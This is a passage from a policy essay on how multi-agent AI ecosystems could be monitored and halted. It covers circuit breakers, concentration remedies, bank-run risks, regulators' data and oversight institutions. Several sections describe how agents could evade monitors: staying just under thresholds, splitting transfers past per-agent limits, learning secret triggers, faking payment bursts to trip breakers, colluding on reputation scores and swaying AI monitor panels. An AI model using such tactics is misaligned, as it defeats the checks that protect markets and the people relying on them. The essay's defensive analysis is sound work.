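Reid and colleagues conclude that open environments have, by default, neither a vantage point for monitoring nor an operator to run it. No platform sits between the agents, so their interactions aren't visible in any single place, and no one has the job of collecting and analysing the data. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Anyone can look at the payments on the x402 ledger, but the ledger doesn't make anyone responsible for watching them. Cloudflare has the staff and equipment to watch traffic, but it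 can see only what passes through its network.

A shared system is unlikely to appear without coordination, because each participant would bear some of the cost while everyone would benefit. Partial data can still help estimate the number of agents. Suppose one website identifies 2,000 agents, another identifies 1,500, and 300 appear on both lists. If agents visit the two sites independently, there are about 2,000 × 1,500 / 300 = 10,000 in total. This estimate requires both sites to use the same identifiers and leaves out agents that hide from both.

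### Privacy, trade secrets and what the remedies cost

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people used to do themselves, information about agents may amount to information about their users. A personal assistant's log could reveal an illness or a search for a new job. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because a few deployers handle so much of the agents' activity. Governments or deployers could abuse this access. Data protection law may also treat the logs as personal data.

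Companies also object that their logs could reveal what they pay suppliers or the highest price their agents would accept. A badly designed monitor could even help sellers keep prices high, a harm it was meant to detect, by letting them see one another's prices and plans.

Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them means for the people the agents act for. For most of the measures here, a monitor needs to know whether two agents have the same principal, but not who that principal is, so codes could replace names. But codes offer only moderate protection, because a distinctive pattern of purchases can still identify a person. Organisations must also use matching codes, or nobody can link their records.

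**Aggregate statistics** reveal less. A marketplace could publish its HHI by agent without releasing any transaction records. But anyone who later suspected that several agents had the same owner couldn't use the published figure to calculate the HHI by owner.

Totals can still reveal individual figures unless the publisher adds random noise. Differential privacy is a formal standard for how much to add. At a fairly strict setting (ε = 0.1), a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count of agents, which hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. A count of payments needs 1,000 times as much noise to hide an agent that might make 1,000 of them.

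Sampling reduces the data collected, but it removes links from the recorded chains of events. If the true loop gain is 0.9, the variance of event counts over long periods is 100 times their mean. Keeping a random 1% of the records lowers this ratio to 1.99, and a monitor that ignored the sampling would estimate a gain of only 0.29. A monitor that knows the sampling rate can correct the estimate, but the correction multiplies any error in the measured ratio by 100.

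Keeping every record for a random 1% of tasks would be better. This preserves chains of delegation if every organisation passes on the same task number. This method would still miss agents that react to a price instead of a message.

Under **limited access**, organisations keep the detailed records they make. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators could request identifiable records if they show a compelling need, perhaps with approval from an independent adjudicator. This protects most users but takes time, and a loop may be over within seconds. Investigators also have to suspect something before they know what to request.

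A monitor could also collect identifiable data only above a threshold, as the CFTC does for large futures traders. An owner might avoid the threshold by spreading trades over many agents, unless the monitor can link those agents.

**Secure computation** lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data, as in Kohli's method for measuring correlation between wealth managers' clients. The organisations have to agree on the calculation in advance, so the monitor can't explore the records when something unexpected happens. Organisations can also enter false figures, which are harder to detect when nobody else can see them.

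## What should a warning trigger?

For measurements of loop gain or HHI to help prevent harm, somebody has to decide in advance which level counts as a warning, who acts on it and what they may do. A fast loop leaves no time to decide this once it is running.

The response should also depend on how reliable the warning is. If only 1.8% of alarms are right, as in the earlier example, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the burden of each response is less than about 1/56 of the harm it would prevent in a real crisis. Checking some logs might pass this test, but shutting down a marketplace probably wouldn't.

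### A ladder of responses

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several steps. Their triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of a resource, and a burst of new tools. The mildest responses raise transaction costs or limit the request rates of particular agents, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity. The table adds inspection as a first step, along with some illustrative triggers.

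| Step | Example of a trigger | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Transactions or new tools double within an hour | Somebody checks the records | Staff time |
| Slowing | The rise continues and no known event explains it | Rate limits or fees for the fastest agents | Delays and higher prices |
| Partial halt | One group takes most of the spare servers | Quotas, or quarantine for that group | Its users' tasks stall |
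| Full halt | Failures spread despite the earlier steps | A pause on all non-essential activity | Everyone's tasks stall |

A fee can stop a loop by lowering its gain. If each action sets off 1.1 others, and a fee deters a fifth of those, the gain falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and the average chain ends after about eight actions. A rate limit that only postpones the same actions allows more time to respond but leaves the gain unchanged.

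In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tested some of these measures in small simulated markets, where honest agents dealt with opportunistic, deceptive or hostile ones. They scored each accepted deal by its estimated probability of being harmful. Raising a transaction tax from 0 to 30% cut total welfare from 136 to 72, while the average harm score rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. But most of the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to prices, so the result shows how much a tax can reduce welfare but gives little evidence of whether it would deter anyone.

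They also tried a breaker that froze an agent when its recent harm score passed a threshold. Average harm was lowest, at 0.300, with the threshold at 0.35. It was 0.333 with a looser threshold of 0.50 and 0.335 with a tighter one of 0.20. The tighter threshold also cut welfare by about two thirds. Since ordinary deals scored around 0.3, the tightest breaker probably froze agents for normal behaviour.

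A breaker that triggers only after losses occur can also act too late. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a fleet of agents whose operator can tolerate a fixed total loss. When a breaker stopped the fleet at that limit, total losses reached 1.03 times the limit if losses were detected instantly, but 2.2 times if they were detected 50 time steps late. Separate limits on each agent kept total losses within the fleet's limit with ten agents, but with a thousand, losses reached 48 times that limit even though every agent stayed within its own. When agents had to reserve part of the tolerable loss in a shared ledger before acting, total losses stayed at about 0.48 times the limit for every fleet size. This requires an operator that can enforce the rule on every agent.

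### The record of stock-market circuit breakers

US stock markets have the longest record of automatic halts. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes how regulators and exchanges chose these levels.

The original thresholds, from 1988, were equivalent to falls of about 12% and 19%. By October 1997, they had become much tighter. A fall of 4.5% halted trading for half an hour, prices kept dropping after it resumed, and a second trigger closed the market with a loss of about 7%. The exchanges then widened the levels to 10%, 20% and 30%. The market fell about 9% in the 2010 flash crash without reaching the first level, so the exchanges tightened the levels again.

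Trading halted at the new levels on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as fear of the pandemic spread. On 16 March, the index fell past the 7% level one second after the market opened. The Working Group, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

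That doesn't show what would have happened without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading reopened, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. Finance professor Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts, and told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without them.

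China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) reports that it shut the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January. The second time, according to the German broadcaster DW, prices fell to the 7% limit only one minute after the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that the breaker had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) adds that analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together. The US had made much the same mistake in 1997.

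#### Do traders rush to act before a halt?

If traders expect a halt, they may sell early and trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), investors become less willing to hold shares as the threshold approaches, because they can't sell to reduce their risk during a halt. Trading data for E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 fit this prediction, with price swings growing faster the closer the market came to a halt. But bad news also makes prices swing, and the two effects are hard to separate.

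Evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Research by the exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without being drawn to 7%, and that on the four days with halts it stopped falling at various points between 8% and 12.2%. A few days in one month can't settle the question. They also provide no evidence about the 20% trigger, which gives investors more reason to rush because it would shut them out for the rest of the day.

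Basing the halt on something other than the price level might weaken the effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues on theoretical grounds that a trigger based on volatility attracts prices less strongly.

### What carries over to agents

The stock-market record suggests setting thresholds far apart and well outside normal fluctuations, and making halts long enough for somebody to use the time. Agents might also rush to act before a halt. If a cloud provider announced that it would refuse new rentals once it was 90% full, agents that needed servers would have a reason to rent them at 80%.

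The greatest difference is that no single organization can stop all agents. Even US markets, with few venues and rehearsed procedures, didn't stop together in March 2020. Staff at the futures exchange CME halted trading manually after hearing of each breach on a conference call. They were about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues design their circuit breakers for a controlled market in which every agent has a registered identity. On the open internet, each cloud provider, payment service or registry can halt only the part it controls.

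A partial halt can push the problem elsewhere. If a marketplace with 40% of all activity closes and its agents move to the remaining ones, activity there rises by 67%. The agents might take a harmful loop with them, or overload a marketplace that had been working well. Operators would have to agree beforehand on when to slow down together, but an operator that stayed open could win its rivals' customers.

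### Slower remedies for concentration

Halting an agent that many others depend on would disrupt them just as its failure would. Concentration usually develops over months, which leaves time for gentler measures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and inspecting owners or groups of agents that keep seeking more power.

A **cap** could, for example, prevent any owner from handling more than 30% of a market's payments. This limits the damage if that owner fails, but it also turns customers away from a service that may have grown because it was the best. The owner might also comply only on paper, by dividing the business among several companies it still controls.

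**Progressive charges**, which rise faster than an owner's share, are less abrupt but also reward owners for splitting their holdings. If the charge is proportional to the square of the share, an owner with 40% of the market can cut the total bill by three quarters by dividing that share equally among four companies. A charge proportional to the share itself would remove this incentive, but it would no longer discourage size. AITRAP offers little guidance because it made its tax milder and changed other rules in the same week.

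**Spare suppliers** reduce dependence without penalising anyone's success. They are expensive, though, because rivals have to keep capacity idle, and they help only if they don't share a data centre with the main supplier. Owners could check that a backup works by regularly sending it a small share of their agents' work.

**Portable reputation** would let an agent take its ratings from one marketplace to another, making it easier to leave a dominant marketplace. Each agent would need an identity that persists across marketplaces, since otherwise an agent with bad ratings could return under a new name. Portability could also make a leading agent harder to displace by giving it a head start in every market it enters.

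The right response depends on which failure we want to prevent. For example, extra providers can limit the damage from a single bad one without preventing agents from all selling at once, as in Kohli's simulation.

### Fixed targets and hidden triggers

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, agents and their owners have a reason to stay just below it, whether or not this makes them safer. Aiersilan and Savitt scripted some agents to do this in one of their seven simulated markets. The average harm score there was 0.353, compared with 0.300 in a baseline market without such agents. Yet this market also had the highest welfare of the seven, so anyone measuring only economic activity would have thought it healthy.

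Limits on single actions are especially weak because an agent can split a large action into small ones. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, a $1.5 million transfer split this way got past the limits on individual agents. The paper's shared ledger let only $459,000 through because it counted the total amount at risk, regardless of the number of pieces.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend metrics that change over time and triggers that participants can't see. Reid and colleagues also want to hide the triggers for breakers on shared resources. The US Federal Reserve faces the same choice with its annual stress test, which estimates whether large banks could keep lending in a severe recession and helps set how much capital they must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposes publishing the test's models and inviting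 comments on them.

Barr (2025), a member of the Federal Reserve's board, opposed this in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Barr expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look safer just for the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and crowd into the same assets, creating a "model monoculture". They would mostly object to models that set capital requirements too high, not too low, so public comment would gradually weaken the test. Publication is also hard to reverse, because banks would still know the models.

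Openness also takes time. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first take into account public feedback on its stress test models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because this froze the buffers at outdated levels. A year's delay would be far worse for agents, because their owners can replace the underlying model overnight.

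But keeping the threshold secret is also dangerous. If a marketplace freezes an agent, the agent's owner can't show that the rule was wrong, or that the marketplace applied it only to competitors, without knowing the rule. Firms also can't plan around a limit they don't know. And the threshold may not stay secret, because agents can learn roughly where it is by observing when others get stopped.

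Secrecy is easier to justify for the lower steps of the ladder, where a mistake subjects an agent's owner to little more than a closer look. The rules for halts should be public, along with the reasons for them and a way to appeal. If an exact threshold has to stay secret for a while, the operator could combine it with a random code and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the two in advance. Revealing both later would let anyone check that the operator hadn't changed the threshold since.

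### Restarting and undoing changes

Stock exchanges restart trading after a fixed time. Each share's main exchange holds an auction to set a single price from the waiting orders, while the other exchanges wait. Tomašev and colleagues would instead restart a system only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Restarting after a fixed time prevents endless halts but can set off the same loop again, as happened in China. Waiting for a diagnosis avoids this, but somebody needs the authority to make the diagnosis and a deadline for making it. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, safeguards against hostile agents eventually stopped all activity, including that of the four honest agents.

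Restarting in stages prevents all the agents from returning at once, but a system that is stable in the first stage can become unstable later. If each action affects a fixed share of the active agents, the loop gain is proportional to how many are active. Suppose the gain is 1.5 when all of them are active. With half of them back, the gain is 0.75 and the system looks stable, but it becomes unstable once more than two thirds have returned. The operator should therefore estimate the gain at each stage and use it to work out what the gain would be with all the agents active.

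Undoing a bad change is harder when several registries have copied it. Suppose three registries list a tool that an attacker has altered. If two restore the last good version and the third doesn't, agents can keep installing the altered version from the third, and the other two may copy it back. All three first need to block the altered version, using a fingerprint of its code to recognize it even under a different name or version number. They can then restore the last good version and warn everyone who installed the altered one.

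Restoring the tool doesn't undo what agents did with it. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which a principal can stop a transaction before it becomes final, and cancellation windows for large commitments. These also delay legitimate transactions, and they can't recall leaked data. Different markets may also reverse different trades. In March 2020, US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began, while the late trades at CME stood. A trader who had used a trade on one market to offset a trade on the other could have been left with only one of the two.

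A mistaken halt can do serious harm. Agents may stop after paying for something but before arranging its delivery, or after cancelling an old booking but before making a new one. An attacker could also trigger a breaker deliberately. Wallets can pay themselves almost for free on x402, so an attacker could fake a burst of transactions to shut down a market whose breaker reacts only to the number of payments. The operator also has to decide in advance which activity is essential, because a pause that included a utility's agents could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

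## Who could do the monitoring, and who would watch the monitor?

No existing organisation can both observe how agents with different owners affect one another and order all of them to stop, though several could do part of the job. Financial authorities have made the most progress because they can demand information from banks and trading firms, but even they have no direct measure of how AI models interact.

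### What each candidate can see and compel

| Candidate | What it can see | Whom it can compel | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operators | Activity on their own platform | Members, through the terms of service | Registered and blocked agents |
| Model makers | Requests to their own models, from many owners | Customers, through the terms of service | Tested models before release |
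| AI safety institutes | Models that developers share, and public listings | Usually nobody | Tested models' hacking skills and mapped public tools |
| Financial authorities | Firms they supervise | Those firms | Surveyed firms and simulated herding |
| Competition authorities | Records they demand in an investigation | Firms under investigation or planning to merge | Investigated pricing and mergers |
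| Standards bodies | Little beyond what members share | Nobody | Drafted protocols for identifying agents |
| International organisations | What national authorities share | Usually nobody | Proposed indicators |

Companies can often see more of what agents are doing than public authorities can, but they have less reason to use that information for the public's benefit. The maker of a popular model receives requests from thousands of owners' agents, so it might notice that many of them are about to sell the same asset. It could limit those customers' use of the model, but it earns money from their activity, and many customers would object if it studied their trading plans.

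Competition authorities can demand internal documents and impose fines, but the law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, not matching a rival's price. If margins rise because sellers' algorithms match every price cut, as may have happened at German petrol stations, an authority could find that buyers were harmed but no law was broken.

A standard has little effect until somebody with power requires it. The IETF's draft for signing web requests would matter much more if banks turned away agents that didn't sign their requests.

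### Warnings about agents in markets

Agents don't yet do much trading by themselves. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, in *Agents of change* (2026). Breeden warned other central bankers in June that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify price swings when a market is already under stress, especially if their goals have drifted from the original ones. Even if each firm managed its own models well, somebody would still have to observe and contain the combined result.

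The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to experiment with simulations that could show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether to build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading market-wide. An exchange can halt trading without knowing anything about the agents, including their objectives, which an outsider would struggle to check.

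The speech may mark a change of policy. Seers (2026), covering it for Reuters, noted that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI, and Breeden rejected the accusation in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In its defence, the Bank cited tests for herding, which Reuters describes in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). By June, Breeden was saying that the Bank's rules were not built for autonomous agents and that a person probably couldn't approve everything agents do.

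### Agents and bank runs

A bank run is a feedback loop in which withdrawals weaken a bank, giving other customers a reason to withdraw. Michael Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, warned in November that agents could speed up such runs. Customers once had to make transfers themselves, but an agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes Barr warning of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks and regulators to respond in their usual ways.

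Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank couldn't verify that the agent was authentic or that the customer had agreed. Barr's remedies include strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr also warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data might react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. Barr acknowledged that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, so this risk is less immediate than that of the unverified agents that banks already report.

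People disagree about how soon AI agents could cause a bank run. Banking Dive reports that Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, told bank regulators in June that they were unprepared for one. Foster said that with agents, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 could have taken seconds instead of hours. But the experts cited in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) pointed to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia.

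The answer depends partly on how much money agents control. Suppose a bank can pay out 20% of its deposits at short notice. If agents control 5% of deposits, they can't exhaust that money even by withdrawing everything at once, although they might alarm other customers. If they control 40%, the bank runs short once they withdraw more than half of their deposits. A monitor would want to know what share of deposits agents can move and how similarly they react, but banks can't supply either number unless they can reliably identify agents.

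VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* proposes that authorities acquire AI systems that connect directly to those of financial firms, and that they set up emergency lending that starts automatically. These measures could let authorities respond as fast as a run develops. But a bank that expects automatic help might hold less cash, and an attacker might try to trigger the lending.

### What financial authorities collect

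The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) shows that monitoring in finance still needs much work. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind them. Its survey in early 2025 drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

A large majority of the authorities collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms, and most of these exercises were voluntary. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. A feedback loop that takes one second per round could complete more than 31 million rounds between two annual surveys. The surveys can help show where a loop might form, but they can't detect one in progress.

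Authorities knew least about whether AI makes firms act alike. Only a few collected any data on this, and the Board found no direct indicator of it, such as a measure of interactions between AI models. Even simple counts were hard to compare, because some firms reported a model they had adapted from an outside supplier as the supplier's, while others reported it as their own. Many AI suppliers also fall outside the authorities' powers because they aren't financial firms.

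The Board therefore proposes mostly indirect indicators. The last column below lists some of their limits.

| Proposed indicator | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms using each popular model or data source | A possible monoculture | How much money follows each model's output |
| Association between AI adoption and price movements | Markets that behave differently as AI spreads | Whether AI caused the difference |
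| How autonomously AI acts in important markets | Places where people may be too slow to intervene | Whether agents react to one another |
| Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or closely connected suppliers | Possible chokepoints | Shared suppliers that nobody has disclosed |
| Cost and performance of competing AI services | Whether substitutes exist | Whether they have spare capacity |

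Outages offer a way to study cause and effect. The Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. If an outage is unrelated to the market, any change in trading during it is evidence that traders rely on the service. Authorities could repeat the analysis for the overlapping outages of September 2026, although people who switched between services would make the result less clear.

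The authorities the Board interviewed preferred rules that apply equally to any technology, and planned to add AI-specific ones only if necessary. This keeps the rules consistent, but a monitor may not get the information it needs. For example, a report of an operational failure may not mention that an agent was involved.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report some of the harm that agents could cause. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure safely or assess people's creditworthiness, must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without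 undue delay, and must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Act's reporting rules can cover harm from the interaction of several companies' agents, because a system can contribute to a serious incident indirectly. In the fictional cloud outage, the provider of the power utility's agent might have to report the blackout. But each provider is responsible only for its own system, and the Act doesn't require anyone to collect the records of all the companies involved or report a pattern that no single system caused. The agents that rented servers probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

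The duties on systemic risk have a similar gap because the Act defines this risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition could cover harm that spreads because thousands of companies use one such model, but probably not a feedback loop between simple agents like the two pricing bots on Amazon.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The 2024 text is therefore less reliable on when the duties start than on what they cover.

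### Who would pay, and who could refuse?

**A shared incident centre** would probably be the easiest new body to start. In cybersecurity, computer emergency response teams (CERTs) collect reports of attacks, warn other organisations and coordinate repairs. If one registry reported a tampered tool, a similar centre for agents could tell the other registries to block it. Governments or member subscriptions could fund the centre.

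Reid and colleagues point out that operators have no forum for acting jointly and no clear legal protection if they do. An operator that halted shared infrastructure might face legal claims from everyone it interrupted. Rivals that agreed to suspend services together might worry about breaking competition law.

Finance already has some of what such a centre would need. *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026) describes roundtables on AI that the US Financial Stability Oversight Council has convened for public and private participants. The Financial Stability Board also has a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents. A version for agents would have to record the other agents involved as well as the one that failed.

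Operators could refuse to join unless a law or a major customer required them to, and those that joined might hide embarrassing incidents. Confidential reporting would help, but the public would be less able to judge how well the centre works.

**A public-interest identity issuer** would give agents credentials that others could check, as Let's Encrypt does for websites. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could set one up with government funding, but none has taken this on. A commercial platform has little incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control.

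The job is also harder than issuing website certificates. Software can check that somebody controls a web address, but linking an agent to its principal means checking the identity of a person or company. Reid and colleagues note that existing identity checks, which rely on state documents, phone numbers or payment cards, are not easy to scale. A free service would therefore need a continuing subsidy.

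Owners could refuse to get credentials, but banks and websites could then refuse their agents. Those refusals would make the system effective, but would also exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

**Independent certified overseers** could work like company auditors. A public authority would license them, operators would open their records to them, and they would report serious problems to the authority. Trade secrets would stay within a small group. But if operators chose and paid their own overseers, an overseer that raised too many alarms might lose its clients. The authority would avoid this by assigning the overseers itself and paying them from a levy on all operators. Foreign operators and people who run their own agents could still refuse oversight, unless the services they depend on required a certificate.

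**Federated monitoring by volunteers** would let participants keep the records and share only statistics or alerts. Each participant would pay its own costs, but Reid and colleagues point out that the kind of institution that would run the system is unsettled.

Anyone could refuse to join, and operators with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. Suppose that 10% of operators manipulate markets, and that 20% of the manipulators join, compared with 80% of the honest operators. Only 2.7% of participants would then be manipulators, so a monitor that treated participants as typical of all operators would greatly underestimate the problem.

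### The monitor as a fragile concentration

A body that could see and halt every agent would itself be a fragile concentration of power. If it made a mistake, it could stop many markets at once. A government that captured it could freeze the agents of journalists or political opponents. A company with an ally inside could learn its rivals' prices. Harm could also follow if the monitor suddenly disappeared and the agents' owners had let their own safeguards lapse because they relied on it.

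The monitored agents might also corrupt the monitor's evidence. Reid and colleagues discuss Project NANDA, an effort at MIT to build a federated registry with reputation scores for agents. The scores draw on agents' reports about one another, so agents could collude to distort them, and no operator is responsible for their accuracy.

Using AI monitors adds another weakness. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversarial agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. A panel of AI monitors that discussed each alarm could be vulnerable in the same way, so each monitor should record its judgement before seeing the others'. The VoxEU proposal recommends that authorities outsource critical AI functions to vendors. If a vendor also supplied the firms under supervision, one failure could disable both the firms' agents and their monitor.

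#### Several monitors

Requiring more than one monitor to agree before halting agents makes that power harder to abuse. Suppose there are three monitors, each with an independent 1% chance of being captured in a given year. If any one of them can halt all agents, the chance that a captured monitor can do so is about 3%. If two have to agree, the chance that captured monitors can order a halt falls to about 0.03%.

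This assumes that the captures are independent. If half of each monitor's risk came from software that all three used, the chance would be at least 0.5%, about 17 times higher. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that their own layers of defence provide robust protection only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. The monitors would therefore need different suppliers and sources of funding, and should preferably answer to different governments.

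More monitors also make the data less safe. If all three hold complete records, anyone who captures one of them can expose all the data. It is safer to leave the records with their owners and let monitors request particular statistics.

#### Separated powers

Another safeguard is to let the monitor observe the ecosystem but not halt any part of it. The monitor could raise an alarm, and exchanges, cloud providers and payment services would decide whether to halt the parts they control. A captured monitor could still mislead them but couldn't stop anything directly.

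However, handing over the decision takes time. If a loop has a gain of 1.1 and each round takes one second, activity grows about 300-fold during a one-minute delay. A sensible compromise would let any one monitor automatically trigger a mild slowdown, which would end after a few minutes unless a second body confirmed it. A full halt would always require both bodies to agree.

#### Audit and appeal

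The law requires the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to publish a report on financial stability twice a year and to give its reasons when it uses certain powers (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026). A monitor of AI agents could have similar duties but would need to explain each halt within days. An outside auditor could also review a log of every record the monitor's staff looked up, which would help detect spying that never led to a halt.

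Owners could appeal against a halt, but an appeal would come too late for a customer whose payment failed during a mistaken halt. The monitor should therefore have a fund to compensate people harmed by its clear errors, though unlimited liability could deter it from acting in a real crisis.

#### Narrow mandates

A monitor with a narrow mandate can do less damage. For example, the law could let a payments monitor look for runaway activity but forbid it from passing records to tax collectors or the police without a court order. The monitor would also have no authority over agents that write code or book travel.

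However, harmful loops can cross these boundaries. In the fictional cloud outage, a cloud monitor would see the rush for servers and an energy monitor would see the jump in demand, but neither would see the whole chain. The monitors could share alerts, such as a warning that demand had doubled within ten minutes, without sharing the underlying records. This would probably catch a large cascade, but it could miss one that looked minor in every sector.

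Tomašev and colleagues warn that centralised oversight may not be possible, which would rule out a single public body with power over all agents. The more immediate risk is that a company that already carries much of the agents' traffic, or supplies the models they run on, becomes the monitor by default. It could watch and block agents under its own terms of service, with no public mandate and no duty to explain its decisions. The law could therefore apply the same rules on audit, appeal and use of data to any company that controls access for a large share of agents.
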